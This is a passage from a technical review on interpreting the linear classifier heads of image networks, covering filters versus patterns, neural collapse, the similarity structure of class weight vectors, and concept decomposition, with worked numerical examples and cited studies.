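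### How far the weights are from the pattern in practice

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured the gap in two language models in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They recorded the models' internal states during step-by-step reasoning and copied each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A probe was used to predict, from the state alone, whether copying it would produce the right answer. There were 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models.

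The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 for both models (a cosine of 1 means parallel, and 0 means at right angles). This isn't surprising, because the discriminant formula makes the two vectors exactly parallel and these probes are closely related to that discriminant. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73° and 77°. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the weights are clearly related to the pattern. But at these cosines, only 9% and 5% of a weight vector's squared length lies along it.

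The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Although any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, the median cosine for the weights was 0.82 and 0.84 in the two models, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

These probes separate states of reasoning rather than kinds of object, and they used features the network had already fixed. A classifier's own head is trained together with its features, which could bring the weights and patterns closer. The numbers show that a large gap is possible in a modern network, but they don't measure the gap for "dog".

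Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, are more optimistic about reading weights directly. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one resting patient, randomly assigned segments to conditions A and B, and added an artificial signal to A at chosen electrodes. The weights of a support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier that tolerates some errors, closely resembled the added signal when it was strong and present at many electrodes. Misleading weights appeared mainly when the signal was weak, and electrodes without any signal rarely ranked among the top ten. They conclude that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but concede that it is hard to know whether this holds for a given dataset.

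This may offer little reassurance about image classifiers. In the discriminant formula, a stronger signal makes w longer but doesn't change its direction, so the improvement probably has to do with the small sample of 116 trials for about 38,000 features. A linear head usually trains on far more images than it has features. The rankings of electrodes also used the absolute values of the weights, so they can't show whether the signs are right. The experiment also didn't vary how the noise was correlated between electrodes.

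### What raises the score

The weight vector is still the right object to study for learning what raises the dog score, because the logit is w_dog · h + b_dog. In the last row of the table, raising the grass feature by 1 while holding the dog feature fixed lowers the logit by 3. Using the pattern's grass entry of +0.4 to predict this change would give the wrong sign.

Adding grass to a photograph is a different matter, because it doesn't hold the dog feature fixed. One more unit of grass raises the grass feature by 1 and, through the leak, the dog feature by 0.5. The logit then changes by

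- 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 for v = 0.5
- 4 × 0.5 + 0 = 2 for v = 0.25
- 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2 for v = 0.1

Adding grass to the image has the same effect on all three classifiers, despite their different grass weights. The effect equals the 2 in the weight formula, which comes from grass being more common around dogs than elsewhere. If it were equally common in both, adding grass would change nothing, although the grass weight would be −0.5/v. A negative weight on grass can therefore keep a classifier from responding to grass too strongly.

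To find out whether "dog" responds to grass, we therefore need the class's filter and the concept's pattern. Their dot product is w_dog · Δh from the opening section, where Δh is the change in the features when grass appears.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose using such patterns instead of probe weights as concept vectors. For a concept that is either present or absent, they prove that the pattern is the difference between the mean features with and without it. In one of their toy examples, the class weights are (1, −1) and the concept moves the features along (1, 1), so it has no effect on the score. The dot product of the class weights with the concept's pattern was correctly zero, but with the probe's weights it was positive or negative depending on the direction of the noise, which would lead a researcher to report a dependence that doesn't exist.

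They then tested the idea on image networks, using concepts they could control: timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of computer-generated birds. They found the true direction of change by comparing the features of matching images with and without the concept. On all three datasets, the patterns matched this direction better than the weights of a support vector machine did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network. The weights were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept, which they were trained to do.

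In the bird dataset, a single body part defines each class, so a network has to use that part. Pahde and colleagues tested three networks for this dependence. Tests with patterns detected it fully in all three, while tests with probe weights missed some of it in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. They also retrained networks to stop using the timestamp by penalising the score's sensitivity along the concept vector. On VGG16, using the pattern as this vector lowered the timestamp's share of the attribution from 62% to 26%, while using the weights of four kinds of probe lowered it only to between 54% and 60%. On the other two networks, the pattern lowered it by just two or three percentage points.

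A pattern computed from ordinary photographs can be misleading too, because it includes whatever else accompanies the concept. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion can't separate correlated processes. In the grass example, suppose half of the photographs show dogs. Photographs with more grass then also contain more dogs, so regressing the dog feature on grass across all of them gives a slope of 0.92, whereas the leak alone would give 0.5. For v = 0.1, the pattern's dot product with the dog weights is 6.2, about three times the effect of adding grass. Pairs of images that differ only in the grass would give the correct value of 2.

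## Neural collapse and the case for weights that encode only the class

Weights differ from patterns because features vary within a class. If every dog image had the same feature vector, the head would have no noise to cancel, and w_dog could point towards dogs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that networks approach this state, which they called neural collapse, when trained for long enough. Neural collapse is the best theoretical reason to expect a class weight vector to encode its class and little else.

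### Four properties of a collapsed network

Papyan and colleagues studied the terminal phase of training, when the network already classifies practically every training image correctly but the loss keeps falling. Write μ_k for the mean feature vector of class k's training images and μ_G for the mean over all classes, so that μ_k − μ_G is the centred class mean. As training goes on, four tendencies appear together:

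1. The features of each class shrink to their mean, so that h = μ_k for every training image of class k.
2. The centred class means become equally long and equally spaced, with the same angle between every pair and that angle as wide as possible. For three classes they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and for four to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.
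3. Each class weight vector lines up with its centred class mean, up to a scale factor that all classes share.
4. The classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the same number of training images for every class and did not randomly crop or flip them. They trained 480 networks for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and kept the learning rate with the best test accuracy for each combination of network and dataset. During training, the lengths of the class means became more equal, the cosines between them approached the predicted value, and the rescaled weights approached the rescaled means. Within-class variation shrank relative to the differences between classes, and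 the networks' decisions on test images increasingly matched the nearest-mean rule.

Training past zero error raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet and from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet.

The first two properties imply the other two for a maximum-margin head, as Papyan and colleagues prove. The weight-decay formula from earlier gives the alignment more directly. Suppose that the features have collapsed, the K classes are equally large, and the classifier gives each image a probability p for its own class and splits the rest equally among the others. The formula then becomes

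λ w_dog = (1 − p)/K · (μ_dog − average of the other class means) = (1 − p)/(K − 1) · (μ_dog − μ_G)

so w_dog is a multiple of the centred dog mean. Collapse also closes the gap between filter and pattern. When the means are equally spaced, the covariance matrix Σ multiplies every vector in the space they span by the same number, so Σw_dog points in the same direction as w_dog. A feature can no longer earn a weight merely by cancelling noise.

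### Why "dog" ends up no closer to "wolf" than to "truck"

The angle between two class weight vectors follows from the fact that centred means sum to zero. Let each have length L, and let every pair have the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum contains K terms of L² and K(K − 1) terms of L²c, so

0 = K L² + K(K − 1) L² c, which gives c = −1/(K − 1)

The weight vectors point in the same directions as the centred means, so they have the same pairwise cosines. The cosine between any two is −0.111 for 10 classes, −0.010 for 100 and −0.001 for 1,000, where the vectors are almost at right angles. No K vectors of equal length can have a lower average pairwise cosine, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative.

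A collapsed network therefore gives "wolf" and "truck" exactly the same logit for a training image of a dog, even though dogs look more like wolves than trucks.

Most proofs that collapse is optimal use the unconstrained features model, which treats each training image's feature vector as a free variable instead of something a network has to compute from pixels. The loss then depends only on the labels. Swapping the names "wolf" and "truck" leaves the problem unchanged, so nothing in it could place dogs nearer to wolves than to trucks. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that this suggests collapse may happen whatever the images show, an idea that Zhu and colleagues supported in 2021 with an experiment on random labels. Collapsed weight vectors are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned what dogs look like.

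Some recent proofs avoid this simplification. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove that in a three-layer network, any solution with a small loss and a small gradient has nearly collapsed features. If the classes are well separated, the loss on new images can vanish at the same time. Their result covers the shrinking of each class but not the equal spacing between classes. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to modern architectures. According to *CÆNL* (2026), the collapse in these models is approximate and gets closer to exact with depth, while in some other deep models a solution that uses fewer dimensions does better than collapse.

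Equal spacing also rules out less than it seems to. Here are three centred class weight vectors on two features, one for fur and one for whatever tells dogs from wolves:

| Class | Fur | Dog rather than wolf |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1.73 |
| wolf | 1 | −1.73 |
| truck | −2 | 0 |

All three vectors have length 2, and every pair has a cosine of −0.5, as the formula requires for K = 3. Yet "dog" and "wolf" have the same positive weight on fur. Their opposite weights on the other feature outweigh this similarity when the cosine is computed. So when every pair of classes has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), no pair is more similar overall than any other, but two classes can still share features.

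### Collapse does not remove the leash

Similarity between classes and dependence on context are separate matters. A weight vector that lines up with the class mean encodes whatever the class's training images have in common, and neural collapse makes it harder to identify what they share.

Suppose leashes appear on 30% of the training dogs and nowhere else, and every training dog has a visible muzzle. Network A's feature extractor outputs the dog mean when it detects a muzzle. Network B's does so when it detects a muzzle or a leash. The two networks give every training image the same feature vector, so they can have identical heads, and both can satisfy all four properties. But B classifies an image of a leash on a coat hook as a dog, and A doesn't. We can't distinguish the networks by measuring their class weight vectors or their training features.

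In network B, the context is in the features, so a new head couldn't remove it.

Concept vectors computed from the training images can't distinguish the two networks either. All images with a leash have the feature vector μ_dog. If the classes are balanced, subtracting the mean feature vector of the images without a leash gives a concept vector that has a cosine of 1 with w_dog. This is true in both networks, even though A ignores leashes. The same happens for collars, tennis balls and anything else that is more common with dogs and equally rare in all the other classes. When the features encode only the class, a concept vector can reflect only how the concept is distributed over the classes.

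The features of new images may still vary within a class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed collapse on training images but found that it failed on test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. According to Yang and colleagues, Galanti and colleagues had reported in 2021 that collapse does carry over to test images, and even to new classes. Where test features vary, researchers can add a leash to a test image and measure how much the dog logit changes. In the example above, this measurement would distinguish A from B only if the muzzle were hidden, because a visible muzzle already produces the full dog feature in both.

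### Structure that survives inside a class

Real networks approach complete collapse but don't reach it, and the small variation that remains can be informative. To test this, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, most of them unrelated, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it had collapsed by the usual measures, with its features in five tight, equally spaced clusters.

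Inside each cluster, however, the two original classes formed separate groups. Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two with an algorithm that did not use the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the network's features to predict the resulting ten groups. Under the best matching of groups to original classes, the classifier was about 93% accurate on the test set, close to a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

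How much structure survives within a merged class depends on how different the original classes are. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group its 100 classes, crabs blended with lobsters, and bicycles blended with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. With random superclasses, the original classes were much easier to separate. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) also finds that, despite apparent collapse, maps of each layer's activity become more variable within a class late in training. These maps are modelled on the connectivity maps of brain imaging.

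By analogy, the features of a nearly collapsed network may still differ slightly between dogs with and without leashes. This needn't affect the dog score. If the two groups differ by 0.01 along some direction in feature space, the dog logit changes by at most 0.01 times the length of w_dog. But a leash probe can give that direction a weight of 1,000 and detect leashes perfectly.

The surviving trace also limits the conclusion about networks A and B. If collapse were complete, no head could tell leashed dogs from unleashed ones on the training images, but when it is only nearly complete, a new head often can if its training allows large enough weights.

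### More classes than dimensions

A feature space of d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 equally spaced vectors. ResNet-18's feature space has 512 dimensions, so the network can't give ImageNet's 1,000 classes equally spaced weight vectors. Language models, which treat every word fragment in the vocabulary as a class, exceed the limit by far more.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied networks in which all feature vectors and class weight vectors have length 1. The features still shrink to their class means and the weights still line up with those means, but the weights instead form a "softmax code", an arrangement that maximizes the smallest distance between any one weight vector and the region spanned by the others.

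With four classes in two dimensions, the best arrangement of the weight vectors is a square. "Dog" then has two neighbours at 90° and one opposite at 180°, and training determines which classes are its neighbours. Jiang and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, often end up closer together than dissimilar ones, such as cat and truck. Forcing a different assignment made the models worse. They confirmed the overall arrangement on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 whose feature vector they had cut to 10 numbers, but only at a small temperature (a number that divides the logits before the softmax). Their theory assumes a temperature close to zero and doesn't cover ordinary training with weight decay.

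In large heads, classes with nearby weight vectors tend to have related meanings. Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, studied heads trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 21,841 classes. For 1,000 of these classes, they compared the nearest neighbours of each weight vector with those given by a text model that used only the class names. The weight vectors matched the text model better than averages of up to 50 images per class did. If the weight vectors were equally spaced, their nearest neighbours would be arbitrary.

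The same heads also provide evidence for part of neural collapse. When Méndez and colleagues ignored the biases and the lengths of the vectors and picked the class with the highest cosine between w_k and h, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about one percentage point or less in five networks. The direction of a weight vector is therefore a good prototype of its class, even where the vectors are not equally spaced.

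### Unequal classes and ordinary training

The theory also assumes that all classes are the same size. In 2021, Fang and colleagues described "minority collapse", in which the weight vectors of rare classes move towards each other when other classes have far more images. A small angle between the weight vectors of two rare dog breeds could then result from their rarity rather than their looks.

Training may also stop well before collapse. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) followed ImageNet networks through training and compared distances between classes in feature space with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy (a bulldog is a dog, a dog is an animal). The correlation rose quickly in the first five passes through the data, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. The networks learned broad categories first; for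 example, a ResNet-50 needed 6 passes to reach 95% of its best accuracy at separating animals, artifacts and everything else, but 64 passes to do the same for three random groups of classes of the same sizes. So the distance between two classes, such as "dog" and "wolf", can depend on when training stopped.

Malashin and colleagues interpret collapse as the end of this process, when each cluster holds a single class and the relations between classes have disappeared. The decline they measured is consistent with that interpretation. However, they first rescaled the features with an algorithm that evens out local distances, so their numbers don't translate directly into angles between weight vectors.

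Collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the terminal phase, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes. On ImageNet it is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and found that the spread within a class was still about a third of the length of the class mean. Papyan and colleagues had used only 600 images per class, roughly half of ImageNet, and no augmentation. Their best ImageNet network had a final test accuracy of 64.5%, while the ResNet-50 that Malashin and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 79%. The networks people use are probably closer to that ResNet-50.

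Whether collapse occurs also depends on settings unrelated to the images. If weight decay applies only to the head, halving the weights and doubling the features leaves every logit unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The loss can then approach zero without collapse, as *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the choice of training algorithm matters as well.

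### Label smoothing pushes classes apart

Label smoothing, a common training setting, directly encourages equal spacing. It changes the target probability from 1 to 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and from 0 to α/K for each other class, where K is the number of classes and α is the amount of smoothing. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 for "dog" and 0.0001 for each other class.

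Suppose a dog image has logits of 12 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and −4 for "truck". With ordinary labels, "wolf" has a probability of about 0.0003, so lowering its logit further barely reduces the loss, and the difference between wolf and truck can persist. With smoothed labels, wolf and truck have the same target probability, 0.0001, so training pushes the wolf probability down and the truck probability up towards it. At that target, their logits are equal and the dog logit exceeds them by log 9001 ≈ 9.1.

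In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) showed this by projecting feature vectors onto the plane through three class weight vectors. For ImageNet, they chose two similar classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, and one unrelated class, a fish called the tench. With ordinary labels, the two kinds of poodle lay close together, and individual poodle images differed in how close they were to the tench. With label smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc, at roughly equal distances from the tench's weight vector. The network's accuracy was 80.9% with or without smoothing.

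The loss of similarity information makes distillation less effective. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Müller and colleagues used dropout (randomly switching off units) to train a teacher on handwritten digits. The teacher's test error was 0.67% and its student's was 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59% but the student's rose to 0.91%. They attribute this to the missing information about which wrong classes an image resembles.

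In two later papers, smoothing weakened the relations between classes. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that smoothing moves similar classes further apart. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) measured the cosine distances between class centres on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and found them all equal with smoothing but not with ordinary labels. Anyone interpreting a small cosine between "dog" and "wolf" should therefore first check whether the network was trained with smoothed labels. Smoothing has little bearing on leashes, however, because it changes only the targets for each class and doesn't break the link between leashes and the dog label.

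### Images with several labels

Collapse makes a different prediction if "leash" is itself a class and an image can have both labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, studied a softmax head whose loss adds up the ordinary cross-entropy for every label an image has. They proved, again with free feature vectors, that the class weight vectors are still equally spaced at the optimum. An image with one label has a feature vector parallel to that label's weight vector, and an image of a leashed dog has

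h = C (w_dog + w_leash)

where C is a positive constant that depends only on the number of labels.

With 10 classes, weight vectors of length 1 and C = 1, this image gives "dog" and "leash" a logit of 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 each and every other class −0.22. A leash on its own gives "dog" a logit of −1/9, the same as any other absent class. The weight vector for "dog" therefore contains nothing that raises its logit when a leash is present, because "leash" has its own weight vector.

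The proof requires at least K − 1 features and the same number of images for every combination of a given number of labels. "Dog and leash" must be as common as "truck and leash", which excludes the co-occurrence that makes leashes a problem. In experiments, Li and colleagues made some pairs of labels more common than others, and in one case left a pair out entirely. The predicted arrangement still appeared as long as the single-label images were balanced. This is encouraging, but the experiments used synthetic combinations of digits and small photographs, along with images of house numbers. The result also doesn't cover heads with a separate sigmoid for each class, which use a different loss.

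## Which class weight vectors lie close together in trained networks

The angles between class weight vectors vary a great deal in real networks, whereas complete neural collapse would make them all equal, with "dog" no closer to "wolf" than to "truck". We can measure these angles without any images, by computing the cosine between every two rows of a trained linear head. Many of the closest pairs belong to classes that look alike, such as two breeds of dog, but others belong to classes that mainly share a setting, such as skis and mountains.

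### What the cosine between two rows measures

If two class weight vectors both have length L and the cosine between them is c, the distance between them is L√(2(1 − c)). Ignoring biases, the two classes' logits on any image differ by at most this distance times the length of the image's feature vector. Classes with close weight vectors therefore get similar logits on every image, including images that show neither class.

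Adding the same vector to every row changes the cosines between rows but not the classifier's probabilities. In the earlier example of equal spacing, the rows were (1, 1.73) for dog, (1, −1.73) for wolf and (−2, 0) for truck, and every pair had a cosine of −0.5. If we add (4, 0) to each row, the cosine between dog and wolf becomes 0.79 and the cosine between dog and truck becomes 0.94, so truck is now dog's nearest neighbour by cosine.

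Subtracting the average row removes this problem, but the studies below use the rows unchanged. The average cosine over all pairs shows how much the shared shift matters. With 100 rows of equal length and an average cosine of 0.01, the average row is about 14% as long as a single row. The average cosines that researchers have reported are close to zero, so a shared shift probably explains little of what they found.

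### Departures from equal spacing

*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) used the cosine between class weight vectors to grade the mistakes that classifiers make on deliberately altered images. In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, 95% of the cosines between ImageNet's 1,000 classes were below 0.1, and the lowest was about −0.25. If the vectors were equally spaced, every cosine would be −0.001. GoogLeNet's feature vector has 1,024 entries, which is enough dimensions for equal spacing.

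The dog breeds formed a visible block of high cosines. Some unrelated classes were close too. Brain coral and jackfruit had a cosine of 0.23, presumably because both have a bumpy surface. Eggnog and mixing bowl had a cosine of 0.25, and almost every eggnog photograph contains a bowl. Yurt and alp had a cosine of 0.137. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to the sky and landscape in both kinds of photograph, but they also point out that a yurt can have the outline of a mountain, and we can't determine from the cosine which of these matters.

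Across four networks, the variance of these cosines averaged 0.0006, or a standard deviation of about 0.025. This is small compared with a cosine of 0.25 but large compared with a typical one. The closest pairs are therefore likely to be the same across networks, but the order of the other pairs may differ.

### Skis near mountains

Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, computed the cosines for 42 ImageNet networks. Of these, 24 were convolutional and 18 were vision transformers, a newer design that compares patches of the image with each other. The reference was WordNet, where two classes count as similar if few steps separate them in the hierarchy. For four classes, these were the five nearest neighbours:

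| Class | Nearest in WordNet | Nearest rows in ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray, stingray, barracouta | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver, sturgeon, stingray |
| ski | lighter, pick, remote control, oil filter, pier | snowmobile, alp, ski mask, bobsled, snowplow |
| sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse, plastic bag, pot | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch, bath towel, punching bag |
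| alp | volcano, promontory, cliff, seashore, coral reef | valley, ski, mountain bike, promontory, volcano |

WordNet groups things by kind, so a ski's neighbours there are other manufactured objects, but in ResNet101 they are mostly things that people photograph in snow. In all five networks whose neighbours Filus and Domańska list, "snowmobile" is the nearest row to "ski" and "alp" is among the nearest five. "Scuba diver" is among the nearest five to "tiger shark" in four of them.

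Skis and bicycles don't look like mountains, so these pairs are good evidence that scenes affect the rows. Their closeness is more striking because training works against it. The formula for trained weights shows that training subtracts from each row the features of images that the classifier mistakes for that row's class. If the classifier sometimes mistakes mountains for skis, training removes some mountain features from the "ski" row, yet the two rows remain close.

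Adding a mountain to a photograph changes the "ski" logit by the dot product of the "ski" row with the resulting change in features. The "alp" row is a filter and may point in a different direction from that change, so the "ski" logit may not rise even if the "ski" and "alp" rows lie close together.

Over all pairs of classes, the rank correlation between the cosines and WordNet similarity ranged from 0.08 (MobileViT-small) to 0.38 (VGG19). One reason these correlations are low is that WordNet similarity ignores whether two classes appear in the same setting. Another is that the correlation counts all 499,500 pairs equally. Most pairs have cosines near zero, and the order of those cosines may be largely noise. But some of the disagreement is probably due to a weakness of the networks. In MobileViT-small, the five nearest neighbours of "ski" include "chain saw", and those of "sleeping bag"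 include "pencil box".

Filus and Domańska also treated each full table of similarities as one long vector and took the cosine between the network's vector and WordNet's. The cosine was between 0.82 and 0.86 for every network. It was 0.82 for MobileViT-small, whose rank correlation was 0.08, so this measure can be high even when the two orderings have little in common.

In networks that locate or outline objects, classes that appear in the same scenes also seem to have weight vectors that lie close together. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) examined five such networks trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. The weight vectors for fire hydrants and road signs were close to those for vehicles, which look little like them but appear on the same streets. Filus and Żarski saw this on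 heat maps of the cosines and did not test it separately.

### Graphs of neighbouring classes

A few striking neighbours are easy to pick out by hand. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, developed a more systematic measure and applied it to eight networks trained on mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every pair of rows and rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1.
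2. Treat the classes as points in a graph, with the rescaled cosines as the strengths of the links, and divide the graph into clusters.
3. Within each cluster, keep only the strongest set of links that connects all the classes without forming a loop (a maximum spanning tree).
4. For each remaining link, find the most specific WordNet category that contains both classes, and average the depths of these categories.

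The top category, "entity", has a depth of 1. A golden retriever and a garbage truck meet at "whole", at depth 4. Any two animals meet at depth 7 or deeper, and any two dogs at depth 14 or deeper. A higher average therefore means the links join more closely related classes.

The average depth was between 6.7 and 7.7, depending on the network and the clustering method. The same procedure gave 8.4 to 9.1 when applied to three of WordNet's own similarity measures, which use the hierarchy itself. The networks came within about one or two levels of these measures, although their training labels contained no information about the hierarchy.

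The average is hard to interpret on its own, because WordNet divides some subjects more finely than others. A link between two dogs contributes at least 14, while a sensible link between two household objects may contribute 6. Filus and colleagues also give no figure for randomly chosen links, so it is unclear how far above chance 7.5 is.

For DINOv2, a network trained without labels, using each class's average feature vector instead of a weight vector gave depths of 7.6 to 7.8. Networks can therefore learn this kind of structure from images alone.

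Filus and colleagues then built a second graph for each network from its confusion matrix, which records how often the network labels images of one class as another. They counted the links that appeared in both graphs. Networks with greater average depth tended to have more links in common. This trend comes from eight networks, and some overlap is expected because classes with close rows always get similar logits.

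The links between distant WordNet categories are the most informative about context. In EfficientNetV2, one such link joined "coral reef" to "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs. Filus and colleagues looked for the images of each class whose feature vectors had the highest and lowest cosines with the other class's row. The images with the lowest cosines showed a reef from a distance and a fish out of water, which suggests that the link comes from photographs of the fish on its reef. Comparing a row with the features of actual images also gives better evidence than the closeness of two rows.

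Other links have less certain explanations. EfficientNetV2 also linked "coral reef" to "bolete", a mushroom that grows in clumps as corals do. MaxViT, which combines convolutions with a transformer, linked "toucan" to "green mamba", perhaps because both animals have green markings and live in similar surroundings. It also linked "robin" to "stage". Filus and colleagues suggest that both classes have sky in the background, and that some instruments on stage resemble the branches robins perch on.

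These are guesses based on a handful of images. The robin link may not need an explanation, because a spanning tree has to link every class in its cluster, even one without a close neighbour, and the rescaled cosine doesn't show how weak such a link is. Even for a strong link, we can't tell from the weights whether the cause is the objects' appearance or their surroundings.

A row can also combine different appearances of one class. In ConvNeXt, hunting dog was linked to lion, lion to arctic fox, arctic fox to white wolf, and white wolf to malamute. Arctic foxes are brownish in summer, like lions, and white in winter, like white wolves. The single row for "arctic fox" has to cover both coats, which may be why it was linked to both lion and white wolf.

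### How the rows move during training

Filus and Żarski trained six networks on mini-ImageNet for 400 passes through the data and tracked the cosines between the rows. The average cosine stayed close to zero. Any K rows that have equal lengths and sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/(K − 1), whether they are equally spaced or form two tight clusters that point in opposite directions. For 100 classes this is −0.010, so an average near that value doesn't show that the rows are equally spaced. Filus and Żarski also trained a transformer with a learning rate so high that it learned almost nothing, and its average cosine followed nearly the same curve as that of a successfully trained one.

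For each class, Filus and Żarski averaged the cosines between its weight vector and those of the nearest 5% of classes. This average rose quickly, peaked after about 15 passes through the training data in convolutional networks and 40 in transformers, and then fell. The average for the most distant 5% followed the opposite pattern. The weight vectors of similar classes therefore moved closer together early in training and partly separated later.

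The gradient from the opening section suggests why. If the classes are balanced and all the weights start at zero, the classifier initially gives every class the same probability, and the first step moves each row towards its centred class mean, μ_k − μ_G. If dogs and wolves have similar features, their rows become similar. Later, the classifier gives truck images almost no probability of being dogs, so they barely affect the "dog" row. Wolf images still affect it, and training subtracts from it the features that wolves share with dogs.

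The later phase moves the rows towards equal spacing, but in these experiments they didn't reach it. After 200 passes, the heat maps still showed separate blocks for animals and manufactured objects, and the cosines had largely stabilised. The networks trained for longer than those of Papyan and colleagues, who had avoided the random changes to the images used here.

Agreement with WordNet grew fastest in the first 25 passes, then declined slightly and levelled off. Malashin and colleagues found a similar rise and decline for distances between classes in feature space. In Filus and Żarski's experiments, transformers ended with higher agreement than convolutional networks. The architecture may not be the cause, because only the transformers were trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels.

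The networks' mistakes changed over the same period. After 5 passes, MobileNetV2 labelled a missile as a dalmatian. After 50, it mostly confused similar classes, such as related dog breeds. After 299, many of the remaining mistakes involved hidden or very small objects, doubtful labels, or photographs of objects from two classes. In that last case, both labels are correct, and the confusion is evidence that the classes appear together. Classes that have close rows and are often confused therefore don't necessarily look alike.

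### Rows as prototypes of their classes

All these comparisons assume that the direction of a row represents its class. The strongest support for this assumption is the test by Méndez and colleagues in the previous section, which classified ImageNet images using only the directions of the rows. For the transformer BEiT, accuracy fell only from 82.71% to 82.10%.

Their other finding from that section, that the rows match a text model's neighbours better than averaged image features do, calls for some caution. The comparison somewhat favours the rows, because the rows reflect all of a class's training images, while the averages used at most 50. In addition, the text model came from CLIP, which learned from captioned images, so its neighbours may partly reflect what people photograph together.

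Méndez and colleagues trained a small network to convert a text model's vector for a class name into that class's weight vector, then used it to produce weight vectors for the classes of other datasets. One of the text models, MPNet, had learned from text alone. With BEiT's image features, it reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten broad classes, compared with 94% for CLIP's text model. On 37 breeds of cat and dog, however, MPNet reached only 36%, while CLIP reached 78%. The meaning of a class name thus seems to predict roughly where the class's weight vector lies, but distinguishing breeds takes information about how they look.

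The rows still differ from the average features of their classes. Méndez and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell rows from averaged image features, and it was right in 399 of 400 test cases. The difference between filters and patterns could explain this. A simpler explanation may be that neural collapse aligns each row with the class's centred mean, whereas an ordinary average also contains the mean of all classes. That extra component could make rows and averages easy to separate even in a fully collapsed network.

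### Context that has no row

The weight vectors for "ski" and "alp" can be neighbours because both are ImageNet classes. "Leash" isn't one of the 1,000 classes, so it has no weight vector that could lie close to the one for "dog".

The "dog" row may still give weight to leashes. Suppose it has a weight of 1 on a leash feature, and every other row has a weight of 0. The leash feature adds nothing to the dot product between "dog" and any other row. It makes the "dog" row longer, which shrinks all its cosines by the same factor and leaves the order of its neighbours unchanged. If "cat" also had a positive weight on leashes, its cosine with "dog" would rise, but a shared positive weight on fur could cause the same rise. To look for leashes in the "dog" row, we need a concept vector for leashes.

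## Breaking a class weight vector into named concepts

Given concept vectors for leashes, fur, grass and so on, the most direct test is to write the class weight vector as a weighted sum of them:

w_k = s_1 q_1 + … + s_n q_n + r

Here q_i is the vector for concept i, s_i is its coefficient, and r is the residual, the part of w_k that the sum fails to reproduce. Taking the dot product of both sides with a feature vector splits the logit in the same way:

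z_k = s_1 (q_1 · h) + … + s_n (q_n · h) + r · h + b_k

This decomposition holds exactly for any list of concepts and any coefficients, because the residual is whatever the weighted sum of concepts leaves out. How much we learn from it depends on the list, the rule for choosing the coefficients and the size of the residual.

### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

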